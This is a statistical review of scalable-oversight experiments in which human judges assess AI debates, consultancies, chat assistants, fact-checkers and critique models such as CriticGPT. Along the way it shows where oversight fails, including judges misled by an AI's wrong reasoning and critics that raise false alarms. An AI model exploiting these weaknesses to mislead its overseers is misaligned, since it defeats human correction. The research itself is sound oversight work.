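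In the main debate condition, judges with erroneous beliefs improved by 24 points and grounded judges by 9. The erroneous judges gained more because they started with twice as many wrong answers. Both groups corrected their wrong answers at almost the same rate (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), so the larger gain does not show that debate works best on people who are mistaken. Even after the debate, the erroneous judges were right only 44% of the time.

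Final accuracy was generally low compared with the 84% to 88% in the hidden-text experiments, where judges could rely on quotations that software had verified. Here judges had no such way to tell a true assertion about Concorde from a false one, which could explain why so many kept their first opinion. The correct answers are also somewhat less certain, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA and did not ask experts to check them.

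### How much of the gain remains when consultancy is the comparison?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy whereas consultancy does not. This conclusion again rests on one change being significant and the other not. In a direct comparison, final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of 8.9 points when calculated before rounding, with an interval from −6 to 24.

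The consultancy group had a larger share of grounded judges (48 of 80, against 47 of 92 for debate), which put debate at a disadvantage. Comparing grounded and erroneous judges separately and averaging the two gains raises debate's advantage to 11 points (interval −4 to 26). Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy gives an advantage of 18.8 points, with an interval that just excludes zero (2 to 36). That figure depends on the low starting accuracy of the 92 debate judges. With all 324 debate readers, the difference in changes is 12.7 points (interval −3 to 28).

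The estimates are consistent with the gain of about 10 points in other studies, but also with no gain. The main weakness is that the consultancy group had only 80 people. The conditions were also separate surveys, with average pay of about £11.50 an hour for consultancy and £17 for debate, so the participants may have differed in motivation. The evidence that consultancy made judges overconfident is stronger, because their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy did not improve.

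Discussion after the debate did not help much. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to each other and rose from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked to AI models. Voting did somewhat better. When the researchers afterwards sorted 216 judges into groups of three and took the majority answer, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debates. The group results are based on the same judgments as the first three rows of the table, so they do not independently confirm that debate helps.

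### The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions

In the last row of the table, judges answered a different question after the debate than before it. A judge might read the debate about the supersonic ban and then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test. If reading about one question improves answers to another, the judge has learned something about the subject rather than just remembering which debater won.

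Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, with p = 1.0. Because the questions differed, Carro and colleagues could not use McNemar's test, so they tested whether 52 correct answers out of 89 is more than guessing would produce. The uncorrected p-value is about 0.14. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which lowers the risk that one of many tests will look significant by chance. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and caps the results at 1. A p-value of 0.14 reaches that cap once the multiplier is 8. The published 1.0 therefore reflects weak evidence and a large number of tests, not a perfect fit between the data and guessing.

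Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because accuracy on the related question (58.4%) was almost the same as on the debated one (57.6%). The interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so accuracy on the related question could be much lower. The interval for accuracy on the related question, 49% to 67%, also includes 50%. The claim is unsupported because the results are compatible with both complete transfer and none. A useful way to test it would be to give the related question to a similar group that had read a debate on another subject.

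### The AI judges had fewer mistakes to correct

According to the study's title, humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, which read the same debates in both argument orders. The table shows the results for the commercial models when the researchers gave them no particular belief. The last two columns are computed from the published percentages, and the human row combines the 324 people above.

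| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was significant after correction (p = .044). But three of the five models corrected their mistakes more often than people did, and all five gave up right answers less often. They gained little because each started with only 14 to 30 wrong answers, presumably having learned most of these facts in training. Those small numbers also make the percentages of corrected answers rough. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only commercial model that debate may have harmed, though its accuracy was 2 points higher after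 debate than after consultancy, with an interval from −6 to 11.

Carro and colleagues created AI judges with false beliefs by instructing models to hold them. The results varied widely. After reading the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20% correct, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The researchers acknowledge that these figures may partly measure how strictly a model follows instructions, because the prompt also told it to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

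Debate clearly harmed one of the small open models, Gemma-3-4B. When the model was not instructed to hold a belief, its accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, mainly because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68% of the time when the correct side opened the debate and 27% when the other side did.

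## Judges helped by an AI assistant or an AI-written critique

Ordinary AI assistants, unlike the consultants in the debate experiments, are usually right more than half the time. A judge who copies every answer from an assistant that is right 75% of the time will be right 75% of the time without catching any errors. Studies of AI assistance therefore need to compare assisted judges with judges working alone, to measure how useful the help was, and with the assistant alone, to measure whether the people contributed anything.

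Three studies allow both comparisons. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with a model while they answered exam questions or questions about stories. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with specialised questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave fact-checkers the output of a model that searches the web. The table shows gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

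| Task and year | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over person alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (2022) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | +18.2 (5 to 31) | +9.8 (1 to 18) |
| Stories, five-minute limit (2022) | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | +28.2 (15 to 41) | +9.9 (2 to 18) |
| Specialised questions, chat (2025) | 55% | 75% | 71% | +16 (11 to 21) | −4 (−7 to −1) |
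| Specialised questions, web research (2025) | 73% | 75% | 74% | +1 (−8 to 10) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Fact-checking, 280 uncertain sentences (2025) | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% | +4.0 (0 to 8) | +12.8 (6 to 19) |

The intervals are reconstructed from the published sample sizes, standard deviations, p-values and intervals. In the first two rows, four people answered the same 100 questions in each condition, and each question is counted only once to be cautious.

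The assistant alone is usually the harder comparison to beat. Suppose that the assistant is right on a share $m$ of the questions, and that the judge gives up a share $g$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

$$m(1-g) + (1-m)\,c$$

which is higher than $m$ only if

$$\frac{c}{g} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

To be more accurate than an assistant that is right 75% of the time, judges must correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be more than nine. Judges who are no worse at spotting errors can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as assistants improve. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that human–AI teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

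### Chatting with an unreliable model in 2022

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed. Their assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained for dialogue, and it was far weaker than current models. The exam questions came from MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for students and professionals, and the story questions came from QuALITY. People had five minutes for each story question and could scroll through the story or ask the model about it. All questions had four options.

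Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, and saw the correct answer after each one, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided condition. Practice seems to have made little difference, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the questions.

The gains of up to 36 points over unaided people in the paper's summary are larger than either figure in the table. The 36-point gain comes from combining four people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote, which was right on 86% of the story questions with the model and 50% without it. On the exam questions, the same kind of vote reduced the gain from 18 points to 12, because voting helped unaided people more than assisted ones.

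The gain over the model alone also depends on how the researchers question the model. When they asked for an answer directly, it was right 57.2% of the time on the exam questions and 59.2% on the stories, about 18 points below the assisted people. It did better when they had it reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that another model rated highest. The table uses these higher figures, which leave a gain of about 10 points. Comparing people with the model at its best is a better test of whether they add something, since better prompting costs much less than human judges.

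Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task whose unaided accuracy was much higher than the others', at 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. They reasoned that sandwiching requires judges who lack some of the model's knowledge or skill. But excluding these two people raises the measured gain. Including them would lift average unaided accuracy to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories. If neither had benefited from the model, the average gains over people alone would have been about 15 and 23 points instead of 18 and 28. The estimates without them come from only four people per task, and the intervals in the table do not show how much the gain would vary among other people.

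### Did people catch the model's errors?

The participants described several ways of testing the model. They asked it in a separate conversation whether each option was true or false, to find where it was uncertain or inconsistent. They trusted it more on facts than on arithmetic. With the stories, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and check it in the text. This agrees with the earlier timed-access experiments, in which quotations helped judges but arguments did not.

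Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for the result on exam questions, which is that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they did not. In both the original data and a replication, people were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. This fits that strategy, but it may also partly be because people talk for longer about harder questions.

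A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose that people either know the answer to an exam question or guess among the four options. Unaided accuracy of 57.2% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model's direct answer on the rest, their accuracy is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 76\%$$

which is almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The calculation is somewhat generous, because it assumes that the model is equally good at the questions people know and the ones they don't. Still, people could have beaten both the model and their own unaided accuracy by about this much without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, about 5 points less than the measured accuracy, so checking quotations may have helped there.

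This matters because the advantage comes from people knowing things that the model does not. As models learn more, fewer such questions will remain.

### Judges who did worse than the assistant

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people without special training would find hard, so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each person's set included exactly three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and recommended the methods that had seemed to work in 2022.

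Judges' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the chat but stayed below the model's 75% (p = .007). Judges were right on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, this implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions it had got right and wrong on the other 18%. Because the model had three times as many right answers as wrong ones, judges would have had to correct 54% of its wrong answers to match its accuracy.

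Even 38% overstates how well judges caught errors. In 20 of the 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40, judges reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or combining several replies. The other 12 included mistaken clicks and judges who had learned nothing useful.

Half of the judges also read an argument for each option before chatting, which resembles a debate with one speech per side. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other judges. The 4-point difference has an interval of about −2 to 10, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Only the judges without the arguments were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but this does not establish that the two groups differed in accuracy.

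The arguments did improve accuracy where the model had been wrong (p < .001). If the effect is real, it could easily be lost in the overall result, because a 16-point improvement on a quarter of the questions raises overall accuracy by only 4 points. But the researchers had not planned the test in advance, and the arguments also made judges' confidence ratings less accurate. Half the judges knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning did better, and this had no significant effect on accuracy.

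### Research guidance that did not help

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave judges much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about translating an English sentence into Lojban, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

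People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% of the time for people without it (p = 0.19). If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the list's effect runs from about −3 to 1 percentage points. The researchers designed the study to detect a gain of about 8 points, and the result clearly rules out a gain that large from this kind of guidance.

Among the first 67 freelancers, those who received the list of questions were less accurate than those who did not (72% against 74%, p = .027). The difference disappeared among the next 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and did not have to use the full 20 minutes. The researchers had not planned to test the two waves separately, so it is uncertain whether the list reduced accuracy. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which helps explain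 the lack of benefit.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer and were right 73% of the time. This suggests that the answer added almost nothing for people who could search the web, but ten people are too few to rule out a gain or loss of several points. The researchers also did not assign them at random. The best two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

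People in the main study became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has read a long explanation can confirm several of its correct details online and come to trust its conclusion too. Alternatively, the hard questions may have misled both GPT-4 and anyone who researched them. Comparing results on the same questions with and without GPT-4's answer would separate the two explanations, but the group that didn't see the answer was very small.

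### Fact-checkers did better with evidence than with verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied what the assistant showed judges, who had to decide whether sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence.

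Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But the AI did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting only 60.5% right. The researchers therefore focused on whether assistance would help people with these sentences, where people had a real chance of improving on the AI.

Ten separate groups of about 72 people took part. One had no assistance, and nine saw different selections of the AI's work. Only search results together with the AI's chosen quotations gave a significant gain, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). This gain would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Its size is also unclear. The paper reports unassisted accuracy as 71.3% where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, which would average about 67% if people rated all of the sentences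 equally often. The gain would then be nearly 6 points rather than 4.

More information did not help more because it raised people's accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly but lowered it on those the AI had judged wrongly. With the quotations, people were right on 79.3% of sentences where the AI was right, 8 points more than without help, and on 64.0% where it was wrong, about the same as without help. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. They were probably right on only about 40% to 50% of the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, since their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the unassisted group's.

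One group saw two sets of reasoning, one for each verdict, with no replies. This debate format did not significantly change accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the group was significantly less accurate than the one with search results and quotations (p = .003). Presenting both sides seems to have kept people from following the AI when it was wrong, but also from benefiting when it was right.

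The researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the majority vote of several people on the other 280 sentences (15% of the set). This raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw the quotations. The 2-point difference between the two groups comes from a 13-point difference on those 280 sentences. The researchers had picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the improvement over the AI may be smaller on new ones.

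Practice could also explain part of the assisted group's advantage. The unassisted ratings came from the first round and the assisted ones from a later round, when many participants had more experience. In a final round, unassisted people were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer produced a significant gain (p = .647). Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy (p = .004), with an odds ratio of about 0.73, which would reduce an unassisted accuracy of 75% to about 69%. A gain measured on beginners may therefore not last as they become more experienced.

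### Critiques that helped people find flaws

In critique studies, people get a list of possible flaws instead of an answer, and researchers usually count how many flaws people find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story takes place in a video game.

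The researchers asked people to write as many different criticisms as they could of summaries written by the model, by people, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some participants saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, and could adopt or edit them. These participants submitted about 50% more criticisms than those without help, in about the same time. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

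People with AI help might submit more criticisms only because they accept bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries whether the critics had found the hidden flaw. Critics found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The paper reports a standard error of 5 points for each figure, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference is about 4 to 32 points.

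The authors also judged whether each criticism was valid. The share of valid criticisms was almost the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), but their number rose with help from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. A judge who rejected a summary because of any criticism would have had more invalid reasons to do so as well as more valid ones.

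### More bugs found, and more false alarms

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In one example, a function is supposed to open only files in a folder called "safedir", and checks whether the file's path begins with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, but it overstated the importance of other problems in the code.

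The researchers used two kinds of bugs, inserted and natural. Contractors created the inserted bugs by adding subtle mistakes to correct-looking code, and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed them. The natural bugs were ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary work, so they tended to be easier to find and less severe. For both kinds, evaluators knew about a bug before they rated the critiques, which helped them agree on whether a critique had mentioned it.

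CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors made fewer comments and often did not know a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues point out that other people could probably have beaten the model.

For the natural bugs, the researchers also tested contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. These teams wrote much more complete critiques than contractors alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped by removing bad comments. Contractors alone produced the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT produced many more, and the teams fell in between.

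Evaluators preferred the teams' critiques to those of contractors alone in 60.4% of comparisons. The paper's 69% interval corresponds to a 95% interval of about 56% to 65%. The 60.4% measures how often evaluators preferred one critique over another for code known to be faulty, so it is not an accuracy rate or a 10-point gain over guessing whether code is correct.

Longer critiques found more bugs but also contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing among them with a score that combined estimated quality with a reward for the number of passages criticised. A larger reward caught more bugs but raised more false alarms. At a given rate of false alarms, teams of people and CriticGPT found more bugs than CriticGPT alone, but the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

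The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and its critiques could have persuaded reviewers to lower their ratings.

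One way to filter out bad criticisms is to criticise them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes experiments in which people evaluated critiques of critiques, written by other people or by AI, and reports that the method was effective. The paper suggests that each new level moves attention from details to general principles, builds on the previous analysis, and lets people compare two positions instead of judging one alone. People tend to be better at comparing things than at rating them separately. But each level adds work and another opinion, so a fair test should give the comparison group equal work, for example through extra votes. The paper also calls for training AI critics to be as effective at this as people were.

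### Why 50% more flaws found is not a gain in accuracy

To know what extra flaws do for judge accuracy, one needs to know how many answers are flawed and how often the judge rejects a good one. Let $f$ be the share of flawed answers, $d$ the share of these that the judge rejects, and $a$ the share of good answers that the judge wrongly rejects, which is the false-alarm rate. The judge's accuracy is

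$$f\,d + (1-f)(1-a)$$

Suppose a judge alone rejects 40% of the flawed answers and 10% of the good ones. With AI-written critiques, the judge rejects 60% of the flawed answers, 50% more than before. The table shows how this affects accuracy for different shares of flawed answers and different numbers of false alarms (good answers wrongly rejected).

| Flawed answers | False-alarm rate with critiques | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with critiques | Gain |
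|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| 50% | 30% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| 20% | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 68% | −12 points |

The same 50% improvement can therefore mean a gain of 10 points or a loss of 12. When few answers are flawed, a small increase in false alarms can cancel the benefit. If 20% are flawed, there are four good answers for every bad one, so a 5-point rise in false alarms cancels out a 20-point rise in detection.

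The example also assumes that each flawed answer has one flaw. If answers have several, people can find 50% more flaws without rejecting any more answers, because the additional flaws may all be in answers they had already rejected.

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted people criticised 54% of the model's summaries and assisted people 78%. For a judge who rejects every criticised summary, assistance would raise accuracy by 24 points if the additional summaries were all flawed, and would lower it by 24 points if they were all good. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since most of the criticisms of the misleading summaries were valid. But many of the extra criticisms were minor, and the study did not include summaries known to be good. Saunders and colleagues had first tried having people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

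McAleese and colleagues measured accuracy directly in a smaller experiment, described in an appendix. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Giving them an AI critique of each solution improved their accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. They had generated many solutions to each problem to get one that passed and one that failed convincingly. They generated only one critique of each, and the critic missed the resulting bugs. The critic was also an early version that did not search for better critiques, so the final CriticGPT might have done better. Even a critic that finds many of the bugs contractors insert may not help people decide which of two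 plausible programs works.

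## How much the gain varies between studies

The effects on judge accuracy in these experiments range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 28. Much of that spread comes from the choice of comparison condition, so the table groups the results by it. In cells with two numbers joined by "and", the first is for the condition with help and the second is for the comparison condition.

| Compared with | Study and form of help | Judges | Questions | Judgments | Accuracy | Gain in points | 95% interval | Odds ratio |
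|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Parrish and colleagues, quotations | 194 | 1,472 | 4,416 each | 67% → 73% | +6.1 | 3 to 9 | 1.3 |
| No help | Parrish and colleagues, quotations and arguments | 194 | 1,472 | 4,416 each | 67% → 71% | +3.4 | 0 to 7 | 1.2 |
| No help | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 21 | 47 and 24 | 477 and 480 | 60% → 78% | +18.2 | 12 to 24 | 2.4 |
| No help | Khan and colleagues, debate | 21 | 47 and 24 | 476 and 480 | 60% → 88% | +28.0 | 23 to 33 | 4.9 |
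| No help | Bowman and colleagues, chat about exam questions | 4 | 100 each | 400 each | 57% → 75% | +18.2 | 5 to 31 | 2.3 |
| No help | Bowman and colleagues, chat about stories | 4 | 100 each | 400 each | 49% → 77% | +28.2 | 15 to 41 | 3.5 |
| No help | Recchia and colleagues, AI answer plus web research | 106 and 10 | 48 | 5,088 and about 480 | 73% → 74% | +1 | −8 to 10 | 1.1 |
| No help | Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations | about 72 each | 280 | – | 69% → 73% | +4.0 | 0 to 8 | 1.2 |
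| Quotations | Parrish and colleagues, one turn of argument | 194 | 1,472 | 4,416 each | 73% → 71% | −2.7 | −6 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Quotations | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | about 13 | – | – | 82% → 80% | −1.7 | −8 to 4 (assumed) | 0.9 |
| Consultancy | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | 106 and 61 | 154 and 96 | 74% → 84% | +10.5 | 0 to 21 | 1.9 |
| Consultancy | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 19 | – | 87 and 76 | 80% → 78% | −2.1 | −15 to 10 | 0.9 |
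| Consultancy | Khan and colleagues, all debates | 21 | 47 | 476 and 477 | 78% → 88% | +9.8 | 5 to 15 | 2.0 |
| Consultancy | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 51 and 68 | 121 | 448 each | 60% → 70% | +10.0 | 4 to 16 | 1.6 |
| Consultancy | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, climate | – | – | – | – | about +4 | −2 to 10 (assumed) | – |
| Consultancy | Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 and 80 | 100 | 92 and 80 | 49% → 58% | +8.9 | −6 to 24 | 1.4 |
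| First answer | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 debate | 51 | 121 | 448 | 63% → 70% | +6.9 | 1 to 13 | 1.4 |
| First answer | Carro and colleagues, all debate readers | 324 | 100 | 324 | 48% → 59% | +10.2 | 5 to 16 | 1.5 |
| First answer | Recchia and colleagues, chat | 192 | – | 768 | 55% → 71% | +16 | 11 to 21 | 2.0 |

All the intervals were reconstructed from published counts, percentages or p-values. One of the two marked "assumed" also depends on a guess about how much the effect of arguments differs between judges, and the other on a guess about the size of the climate study. The before-and-after interval for COVID-19 claims is calculated as if each judge's two answers were unrelated, so it is probably too wide. The table leaves out human debate's 34-point lead over a 50% baseline because nobody measured that baseline.

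Studies of AI-written critiques mostly count flaws instead of correct judgments, so their results need separate scales.

| Study | Measure | Without critiques | With critiques | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Deliberately hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% | +18 points | 4 to 32 (reconstructed) |
| Saunders and colleagues | Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 | +55% | – |
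| McAleese and colleagues | How often evaluators preferred the assisted review | – | 60.4% | 10.4 points above an even split | 56% to 65% for the share (reconstructed) |

### Like comparisons agree better

Every gain over no help is positive, but the range from 1 to 28 points is too wide for chance to explain. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment and by about 3 in the single-turn study, and the two intervals are far apart. Hiding the story from Khan's judges seems to explain only a small part of this difference, because unaided accuracy differed by just 7 points (60% against 67%). The other 17 points come from accuracy with help, which was 88% for Khan's judges, who never saw the story but had time to read three rounds of debate, and 71% for the single-turn judges, who had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and an argument for each answer.

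Equal gains can also mean different things. Khan and colleagues' debates and Bowman and colleagues' story questions both produced 28 points, but judges chose between two options in the first case and four in the second. Suppose that judges know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess among $m$ options on the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On this simple model, the share of known answers rose by 56 percentage points with debate (from 20% to 76%) and by 38 with the chat assistant (from 31% to 69%).

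Compared with quotations alone, both estimates of debate's effect are slightly negative, and their intervals overlap almost completely. A study by Jain and colleagues gives some further support, since fact-checkers who saw AI reasoning for both verdicts were less accurate than those who saw search results and quotations.

The gains over consultancy are also fairly consistent. Five of the six are positive, four of them are between 8.9 and 10.5 points, and all six intervals include every value from 5 to 10 points. The gains vary more as a share of the judges' errors. A gain of about 10 points removed 45% of the errors in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 40% with the human debaters of 2023, but 25% for COVID-19 claims and 17% in Carro and colleagues' study, where judges made far more errors to begin with.

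The early null results and the later gains of 10 points are therefore compatible. But none of these experiments tested human judges on the same questions with debate, with consultancy and with quotations alone. That comparison would show whether debate adds anything to good quotations.

### What a pooled average would hide

A meta-analysis combines results from several studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Combining the 28-point gain over no help with the 2.7-point loss compared with quotations gives a simple average of 13 points and a weighted average of about 6. Neither average is useful, because the two studies measured different effects.

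The consultancy results are better candidates for pooling. A random-effects model treats the true gain as varying from study to study:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2), \quad e_i \sim N(0,s_i^2)$$

Here $y_i$ is the gain measured in study $i$, $\mu$ is the average true gain, $u_i$ is the difference between that study's true gain and the average, and $e_i$ is its sampling error. The standard deviation of the true gains is $\tau$. To estimate it, researchers need enough independent studies of the same comparison, with trustworthy standard errors $s_i$, to tell real variation from sampling error.

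Leaving out the climate result, whose interval is partly a guess, five estimates remain. Their weighted average is 9 points, with an interval from 6 to 12. The usual check for variation is

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \bar y)^2}{s_i^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the weighted average. If all five true gains were equal, $Q$ would be about 4 on average. It is 3.3 here, so the best estimate of $\tau$ is zero. But the 95% confidence interval for $\tau$, computed by a standard method, runs from 0 to about 14 points. Five small studies can't distinguish a gain that is the same everywhere from one that is large in some settings and harmful in others.

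The usual formula puts the true gain in a new study between 4 and 14 points if $\tau$, the standard deviation of true gains across studies, is zero, but between −10 and 27 points if $\tau$ is 5 points, a value well within the range consistent with the data.

The five estimates are not fully independent either. Three of them use hidden stories from QuALITY and come from two papers that share an author, Samuel Bowman. Two of those three also share a pool of judges. The average would also apply only to consultants who argue for the wrong answer half the time.

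### Designs that go with larger gains

Debate improved accuracy most over no help when the story was hidden and judges had time to read the exchange. Its gain over consultancy depends heavily on how well judges do with a consultant. Letting judges ask questions seemed to make a difference in Khan and colleagues' consultancies but not in their debates, and the two belief groups in the COVID-19 study differed after consultancy but hardly at all after debate. With GPT-4, however, the difference between 2023 and the later experiment was mostly in the debates.

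People tend to gain more from an AI assistant when it is more accurate than they are unaided. On the stories, the assistant led by 18 points and people gained 28; on the exam questions, it led by 8 and they gained 18; in the specialised chat, it led by 20 and they gained 16. In the web-research study, it led by only 2 points and they gained 1. On the uncertain fact-checking sentences, the AI was 9 points less accurate than people, but its evidence still improved their accuracy by 4 points. Some of this pattern arises because the lead and the gain are both measured from the unaided score, so if unaided people score low by chance, both look larger.

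These studies cannot show which feature is responsible, because the hidden-text experiments differed from the timed-access ones in several ways. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy by 10 points without a hidden story or verified quotations, so neither feature is necessary for a gain of that size, although either could still increase it. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten studies for each feature analysed, and the consultancy block has only six results.

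### Human–AI combinations in general

The literature on people who make decisions with AI help is much larger. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments with 370 effects.

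The tasks used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, a $g$ of 0.64 would be a gain of about 10 points.

| Human–AI combination compared with | Average $g$ | 95% interval (reported) | $\tau^2$ | Variation beyond sampling error ($I^2$) |
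|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.40 | 93.8% |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 1.19 | 97.7% |

On average, people therefore did better with AI help than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better partner alone. The narrow intervals describe only the averages. A $\tau^2$ of 0.40 means the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.63. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.6 and 1.9, and about one in six is harmful.

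Nearly half of the variation in the gain over people alone was between effects from the same experiment. Changing the task measure or the kind of help within one laboratory changed the gain almost as much as changing laboratories. In the debate experiments, too, the 2023 results for human and GPT-4 debaters differed more than the headline gains of separate research teams.

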